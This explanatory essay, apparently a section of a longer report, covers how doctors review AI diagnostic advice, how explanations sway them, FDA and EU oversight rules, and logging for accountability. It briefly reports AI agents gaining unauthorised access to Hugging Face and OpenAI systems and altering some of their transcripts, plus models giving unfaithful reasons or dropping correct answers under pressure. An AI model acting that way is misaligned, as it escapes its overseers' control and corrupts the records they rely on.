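Underreliance is less visible, because a doctor who ignores good advice makes an error she might have made anyway. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) asked 372 Danish primary care physicians about fictitious patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The physicians made decisions before and after receiving a diagnostic signal. Some learned that the signal came from an AI and others that it came from a dipstick test, but it was equally accurate in both cases.

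Physicians changed their beliefs 41% less in response to the AI than to a dipstick test, and about a third largely ignored the AI. For instance, if a dipstick result would have raised a doctor's estimate of infection from 40% to 70%, the same result from the AI would have raised it only to about 58%. Doctors have long experience with dipsticks, so some of this caution could be sensible in a real clinic, but in the survey it meant discarding equally good information.

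The kidney specialists also failed to use many of GPT-5's correct suggestions. When their first answer was wrong and GPT-5's suggestion was right, they corrected 85 of 178 answers and left 93 wrong.

Bentegeac and colleagues report the opposite failure, in which a clinician changes a right answer after seeing a wrong suggestion, in only one of 69 initially right answers. If 25.4% of first answers were right, 69 right answers imply about 272 answers in total, which is roughly the AI group's share of the trial. The 69 therefore seem to include every initially right answer, even where GPT-5 was also right. Clinicians would have seen wrong advice after far fewer of these answers, so the trial provides little evidence about how well they resist it.

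The kidney specialists gave their own answer before they saw the model's, while the Spanish family doctors saw suggestions throughout the consultation. Answering first may make doctors more likely to keep their own diagnoses, whether right or wrong. This could help explain why the specialists ignored so much good advice and the family doctors adopted so much bad advice, though the trials differed in many other ways.

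### What explanations do to reviewers

Explanations could reduce both failures if reviewers used them to tell good advice from bad. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 American radiologists, who averaged 13.6 years of medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, typing each diagnosis rather than choosing from a list.

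Twenty-four radiologists worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation (24 people), a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications (30), or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis (23). In the last two columns of the table, the first figure is for cases where GPT-4's explanation was correct and the second is for cases where it was wrong.

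| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' change from no AI, in points (95% interval) | Followed GPT-4 when it was right | Followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis only | 75% | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 90.1%, 81.2% | 25.0%, 30.6% |
| List of five | 65% for the first item | +2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 87.7%, 75.0% | 63.3%, 80.0% |
| Step by step | 80% | +12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 90.8%, 94.0% | No such cases, 30.4% |

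The column for cases where GPT-4 was right also shows the radiologists' accuracy, because following GPT-4 in those cases meant giving the right diagnosis. The last column shows how often radiologists followed GPT-4 when it was wrong. Their accuracy in those cases was at most 100% minus that figure, since a radiologist who rejected GPT-4's diagnosis could still give a different wrong one.

Step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct errors, as Spitzer and colleagues conclude, but only in comparison with the list of five diagnoses. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with a step-by-step argument as with a bare diagnosis. The step-by-step argument still had an advantage over the bare diagnosis, partly because radiologists more often accepted correct diagnoses, even when the explanations were faulty. GPT-4 was also right in one more of the 20 cases when it reasoned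 step by step.

The researchers tried to remove GPT-4's own performance from the comparison. After they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was correct, the step-by-step format still had an advantage. When they kept only the cases in which every format was equally right or equally wrong, accuracy was 94.0% with the step-by-step argument, 95.8% with the list and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone. The step-by-step format had no significant benefit in those cases, but the percentages are consistent with a set of only eight cases, which would be too few to rule out a real effect.

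The poor result for the list matters because doctors are used to working with a differential diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses can look complete and discourage a doctor from thinking of a sixth. But GPT-4 got different cases wrong depending on the format, so some of the wrong diagnoses on the lists may simply have been more tempting.

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, found that explanations made all advice more persuasive. They asked 257 Chinese medical students to choose a drug in 15 cases, then showed them advice from GPT-4o, which was right 73.4% of the time. Adding an explanation raised the students' accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. If $p$ is the share of advice that is right, the average effect in points is

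$$6.3p - 4.9(1-p)$$

This is about 3.3 points at the model's actual accuracy and zero when $p$ is about 0.44. If the two effects stayed the same, explanations would help on average unless the model was wrong more than half the time.

Khanna and colleagues nevertheless recommend withholding explanations in some cases, such as when the model's confidence is low. That requires a reliable sign that the advice may be wrong, and a hospital with one could show it to the doctor. Displaying probabilities did not help. When the advice read "70% medication B, 30% medication A", explanations of wrong advice lowered students' scores by 6.6 points, compared with 3.1 when the advice named a single drug.

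Experienced doctors may be less easily misled by an AI's explanations than lay people are. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a *Nature Medicine* study of AI advice on skin conditions, with nearly 800 participants. Explanations written by a language model improved lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Primary care physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to it more. But even the physicians deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before forming their own.

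Explanations can raise reviewers' average accuracy without helping every reviewer. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, explanations raised the average accuracy of 76 dermatologists from 79.9% to 82.7%. Of these dermatologists, 34 improved and 20 got worse. Explanations also do not reliably expose a faulty system. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports an earlier experiment with deliberately biased AI, in which clinicians' accuracy was 61.7% without explanations and 63.9% with them, but the difference was not significant.

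### Whether a reviewer improves on the model

GPT-4 outscored the doctors who used it in the 2024 trial, GPT-5 outscored the kidney specialists, and GPT-4 outscored every group of radiologists. Bentegeac and colleagues add that the model alone scored 90% in Everett and colleagues' trial, more than either group of doctors who worked with it. Someone could argue from these scores that a reviewer makes the result worse.

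Whether that is so depends on how often the reviewer corrects the model and how often she spoils its work. Let $m$ be the model's accuracy, $f$ the share of its errors that she corrects, and $b$ the share of its right answers that she replaces with wrong ones. Review raises accuracy when

$$(1-m)f > mb \qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{f}{b} > \frac{m}{1-m}$$

To raise accuracy when the model is right 70% of the time, a reviewer has to correct its errors at more than 2.3 times the rate at which she changes its right answers to wrong ones. When the model is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to exceed 19. A reviewer who improved an older model's answers can therefore make a newer, more accurate model's answers worse overall, even if she reviews just as well as before.

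In the Spanish simulation, doctors corrected at most 12% of the assistant's errors and did not adopt 18% of its right suggestions. Their first diagnosis was right in 56.4% of assisted consultations, while the assistant's main suggestion was right in 63.6%. The comparison is rough because the assistant could rate several diagnoses as highly likely. In their own analysis, the researchers found no significant difference between the assisted doctors and the assistant alone.

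The assistant heard only the conversation, so its suggestions depended on what the doctor asked. Written cases hide this dependence because someone has already examined the patient and selected the relevant facts. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a systematic review in which language models outperformed people in only 33% of direct comparisons. They did so less often as the tasks became more realistic and the clinicians more experienced.

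*A large language model for complex cardiology care* describes a randomised trial of AMIE, a medical model. General cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations, meaning invented or unsupported statements, in 6.5% of its responses. In one, AMIE reported an abnormality of the heart muscle that the scan report did not explicitly mention. The cardiologists caught most of the hallucinations, and cardiologists working with AMIE made fewer errors overall. The true hallucination rate may be higher than 6.5%, since cardiologists could not report hallucinations they missed.

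The evidence from written cases therefore suggests that strong models are more accurate on average than the doctors who review them. It does not settle what should happen in a clinic, where the model may lack facts that the doctor has. A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy may also be worth having if the errors she prevents are more dangerous than those she introduces.

### How people check in practice

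Most of the German trainees whom Dreher and colleagues interviewed had encountered hallucinations. The trainees most often compared a model's answer with guidelines and established clinical resources. They also looked up its sources, reworded their questions, and asked the model about its answer. If they could not resolve a contradiction, they disregarded the output.

Fourteen of the 17 said that the decision remained with the doctor. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Three acknowledged cases where an output had come close to strongly influencing them. Some thought the temptation was greater for general practitioners because they often have no colleague nearby to ask.

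Another trainee said that noticing a mistake requires "a certain amount of knowledge". This is a problem for anyone who consults a model because they don't know enough themselves. They can still look up a guideline, but asking the model whether it is sure is a much weaker check, since some models change correct answers under slight pressure. The interviews also record only what doctors say they do, and the physicians in the planted-error trial might have given similar accounts.

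These studies all tested clinicians, students or members of the public. The evidence on scientists comes mainly from checks of particular systems, without comparison groups. The scientists who checked Kosmos assessed selected statements one at a time, which is more than most readers of a long report will do. The physicists who graded GPT-6 Astra found the mistakes in their own solutions only by reworking the problems.

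Neither case shows how many errors a scientist would miss in an ordinary reading. Researchers could find out by planting faults in an AI-written analysis and giving it to scientists, as Queen and colleagues did with AI auditors. Asking scientists how much they trust AI would be a poor substitute, because in the experiment with the effective drug, neither participants' attitudes to AI nor how reliable they thought it was predicted how much the labels influenced their treatment decisions. Vinas and colleagues suggest that doctors with research training might be more likely to test a classification against the evidence, but they did not compare these doctors with others.

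### When review helps

Review is most likely to help when the reviewer has her own knowledge or evidence and forms a view before reading the model's. She may then cling to that view, so if the model's diagnosis differs from hers, she should look for a finding that would distinguish the two rather than reread the model's explanation, which would mostly show her how persuasive it is.

Reviewers also do better when something directs their attention to doubtful answers. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. The rating was an average from three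 language models of different families. This group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial cannot show which of the two cues worked. Researchers had inserted the errors, and other models had a fair chance of spotting them, so the rating may be less effective against errors a model makes on its own. If several models make the same error, the light will be green and the doctor may be even less likely to check.

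A general warning may also help, and it doesn't require a second model. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, 175 university students classified fictitious tissue samples with an AI's help, and those told about its errors adopted less of its bias. Their task was very different from a doctor's work in a busy clinic, where a warning that appears on every case may lose its effect.

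A hospital can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by testing them on past cases in a training session. If it plants 50 errors in the model's answers and the reviewers catch 40, the true detection rate for errors of that kind is probably between 67% and 89%. The session should also include many correct answers, some of them surprising, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors.

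## Recording the decision and answering for it

A doctor who acts on a model's answer may have to defend the decision months later to a patient's family or a court. A scientist may have to defend a result to a journal, or to a colleague who can't reproduce it. Both need to show what they knew at the time, what they checked and why they went ahead. The rules on medical AI mostly require things other than the model's written reasons, which people may be tempted to file as the explanation.

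### The American rule on reviewing the basis

American law regulates some software for clinicians as a medical device and exempts the rest. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the US Food and Drug Administration reissued on 29 January, explains how the agency tells them apart. Exempt software has to meet four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, or signals such as an electrocardiogram.
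- It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
- It supports a health professional's judgement and does not replace it.
- Its purpose includes letting the professional "independently review the basis" for each recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

A model that reads X-rays fails the first condition however good its explanations are, but one that turns symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values into a differential diagnosis can pass, provided a clinician reviews and finalises the list.

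Software that fails these conditions counts as a device, and FDA may require clearance or approval before it goes on sale. The conditions cover the maker's product, not what a doctor writes in her notes. They are law, but FDA's advice on how to meet them is not binding.

For the fourth condition, FDA recommends that makers describe the intended users and patients, the information the software needs, how they developed the algorithm, and how it performed in clinical studies. With each recommendation it makes, the software should also show the relevant facts about the patient, including any data that were missing or unexpected.

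In FDA's examples, a program that lists treatments for end-stage kidney disease passes because it names the guideline it follows, shows how the patient's details match the guideline's criteria, and reports missing information. Another program, which suggests follow-up after a mammogram, fails even though its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. It does not adequately disclose which information it uses or whether the training and validation data were independent, and the doctor cannot find out which key variables influenced the recommendation.

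### When the stated basis may be unfaithful

The two examples treat the basis of a recommendation differently. In the kidney example, the basis is a justification, which a doctor can check by comparing the guideline with the patient's record. If the treatment fits both, it is justified even if the model chose it for some other reason.

In the mammogram example, the basis includes what influenced the output, so the model's account of those influences needs to be faithful. A language model will list the variables that supposedly influenced it, but when Bolla and colleagues deleted the concepts that models had cited, most answers stayed the same. FDA does not explain how a developer should show that such a list is accurate. It mentions that some developers may need usability testing, but that would only show whether doctors understand the list.

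A maker that builds on a language model can deal with this by relying on things a doctor can check without trusting the model, such as the inputs, the guideline and its date, and the validation results for similar patients. If the maker also claims that certain findings drove the recommendation, it should support the claim with ablation tests. The doctor also needs to see the whole input, because the model may leave out a test result that makes its recommendation wrong, even if everything it cites supports that recommendation.

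FDA does not accept that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions can meet the fourth condition, because the doctor has no time to review the basis for its output. A program that warns of sepsis is therefore a device. The law firm Covington, in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), notes that FDA still has not defined "time-critical" and lists AI among the subjects the agency did not address. FDA does mention AI techniques, but only as one approach that a maker might describe.

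### The European duties and their dates

The EU's AI Act puts duties on the providers of high-risk AI systems and on deployers, the organisations that use them. The official text on human oversight, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system.

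The European Commission's *Article 13*, on transparency, requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the system's accuracy, the circumstances that could reduce it and, when appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". Neither article requires a provider to show a chain of thought, so a system that hides its reasoning could comply if deployers can interpret the output in another way.

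According to INNOQ's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the instructions, put human oversight in place, train staff and keep logs for at least six months. Six months is short for a hospital, because a patient may complain or sue much later.

None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July, largely because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing systems were late.

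| Systems | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| High-risk uses that the Act lists in its Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under the EU product laws in Annex I, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already in use | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The duties do not apply to other systems already in use when they begin, unless the design of those systems later changes significantly. A private clinic that buys a diagnostic system in early 2028 may therefore use it for years without the protections that a clinic buying one a year later would get.

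The Act's high-risk requirements may never take effect for medical devices. The July regulation took machinery out of the direct requirements, but medical devices got no such exemption, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026). A separate proposal from December 2025 would keep AI medical devices within the Act but exempt them from its high-risk requirements, although the Commission could add specific rules later, according to Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center. The Council of the EU reports that the European Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. A hospital signing a long contract now would do better to include the oversight and logging it wants in the terms.

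### What journals expect of authors

Scientists answer mainly to journals, funders and employers. In 2023 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asked authors to disclose whether and how they had used AI. It also said chatbots should not be listed as authors because they cannot take responsibility for the work. Human authors remain responsible for everything they submit, including anything a model wrote.

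Readers of a disclosure such as "we used a language model to analyse the data" would not learn which analyses the model chose, what it left out or who checked the result. An author who has to answer for those things needs a fuller record than the disclosure.

### Whether opaque reasoning undermines accountability

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI undermines accountability when people cannot monitor it, and that developers must not make AI more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise it. They open with the incidents of 2026, including one in which OpenAI's agents gained unauthorised access to systems at Hugging Face and OpenAI.

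Suppose a model recommends a dose that is too high for a patient with failing kidneys. The doctor may have left out the kidney result, the hospital's software may have dropped it, or the model may have received it and failed to use it. A different party would be at fault in each case. A saved copy of what the doctor entered and what the model received would show which happened, without access to the model's reasoning. But if the model received the result, the model's provider would still need to find out why it made no difference, and preventing a repeat would be much harder without some view of the reasoning.

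One reply is that human experts also give unreliable accounts of their reasoning, yet people still hold them responsible. Courts do not depend on a defendant's account. The legal site Just Security explains that prosecutors can prove a person's state of mind through direct or circumstantial evidence, and sometimes by showing that they deliberately avoided learning the facts.

The reply works well for the people around the model, because an investigator can judge a doctor by what she knew, what she checked and whether a careful colleague would have done the same. It works less well for the model itself, which can't lose a licence or pay damages. When a surgeon's explanation is unconvincing, the hospital can still question her, restrict her practice and watch whether she improves. When a model fails, someone else has to answer for it, and deciding who may require evidence that only the provider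 holds. So O'Keefe and Winter's conclusion is strongest in disputes between a user and a provider, and weaker where the only question is whether a doctor acted reasonably.

### The reviewer who signs without control

If responsibility has to fall on a person, it will often fall on whoever approved the output, even if that person had little chance of finding the error. In an invented example, a hospital gives a doctor four hours to approve 120 assessments drafted by a model. Checking one properly takes five minutes, so checking them all would take ten hours, and she has time for at most 48. If 5% of the drafts are wrong, about six contain errors. Even if she checks a random 48 and finds every error in them, she will still sign between three and four wrong assessments on average.

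Her signature suggests that a doctor reviewed each case, but the hospital had already decided that most would get no real review, so it would be unfair to blame her alone. That reasoning does not excuse a doctor who had 20 minutes, the full notes and the authority to refuse, but approved the draft without reading it.

*Exploring Article 14 of the EU AI Proposal* (2022) found that the draft Act put little emphasis on human overseers' responsibilities. The current text still mainly describes what the provider must make possible. A reviewer with two minutes per case can make little use of the power to override the system, so a hospital should record how much time its reviewers had, what they could see and how often they rejected an output.

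### A record for a diagnosis and for a research result

Both cases in this table are invented. In the first, a doctor consults a model about a breathless patient. In the second, an agent analyses an experiment testing whether switching off a gene slows cell growth. A checksum is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

| Entry | Diagnosis | Research result | What an investigator can establish |
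|---|---|---|---|
| Model and version | GPT-6.2 Astra, through the hospital's software, 3 December 2026, 14:10 | An open-weight model, with a checksum of its parameters | Which system answered, and whether anyone can still run it |
| Settings | High reasoning effort | Temperature 0.6, no steering vector | Whether a rerun is a fair comparison |
| Prompt and inputs | Everything sent, including the vendor's instructions; no diagnosis mentioned | All instructions, with a checksum of the data | What the model received, and what it cannot have used |
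| The person's earlier view | "Pneumonia", saved at 14:06 | "Growth will slow", saved before the run | Whether the model changed the person's mind |
| Model's answer before human input | A clot in the lung first, pneumonia second | Growth slows by 18% (interval 5 to 31) | What the model contributed |
| Edits and later messages | The doctor mentions pneumonia at 14:15, and the model moves it to first place | The scientist restores a plate of cells that the agent had left out | Who introduced each change |
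| Checks | She looks up each cited finding; the "recent surgery" took place in 2019 | A colleague writes a separate analysis and gets 6% (interval −4 to 16) | Whether the decision rested on more than the model's word |
| Decision and reasons | Accepts the first answer and orders a scan, because of a swollen calf and low oxygen | Overrides the agent and does not report an effect, because the interval includes zero | Whether the decision was reasonable at the time |

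The order of the entries matters as much as their content. If the hospital had kept only the end of the conversation, the file would show the model's answer matching the doctor's diagnosis of pneumonia. The earlier entries show that the model first suggested a clot and ranked pneumonia higher only after the doctor mentioned it. The doctor should also save her reasons before the scan result arrives and add the result as a separate entry, because people judge a decision differently once they know how it turned out.

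If the model consulted a guideline, the record should also include the exact section and version, as in the tamper-evident log that Alu and Oluwadare propose. They warn that storing the log on a public blockchain could be too slow for clinical work, and an ordinary database that accepts additions but no edits may be enough.

A doctor who took three minutes to complete this record for each of 25 patients a day would spend 75 minutes on it. Software can fill in everything except her earlier view, her checks and her reasons. If those took 30 seconds per patient, the daily total would be about 12 minutes. The hospital could ask for the full version only when the model's answer affected a serious decision.

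### Why saved reasoning is not proof of cause

Suppose the hospital had used an open-weight model and saved its whole chain of thought, which included "the calf is swollen, so a clot is likely". The text would show that the model wrote this before it answered, not after someone complained. It could reveal a mistake, such as a misread date of surgery. It would not show that the answer depended on the swollen calf, because the model might have suggested a clot from the low oxygen alone.

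An investigator could run an ablation test on the swollen calf. The result would be much better evidence than the sentence in the chain of thought, but it would show how the model tends to behave and could not prove what happened in the original run.

The model may also be unavailable by then. Henry (2026), in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, notes that outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident could not query the main model involved. They relied mostly on the agents' written reasoning, although agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts. If a hospital's software writes the log, a model that answers a doctor's question cannot alter it, so tampering is a smaller concern there than losing the model.

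The doctor's own reasons have a similar weakness. She wrote that she ordered the scan because of the calf finding and the low oxygen, but nobody can repeat her decision without the calf finding to see whether it would change. An investigator can still confirm that both findings were in the notes before she ordered the scan and that they were good grounds for it.
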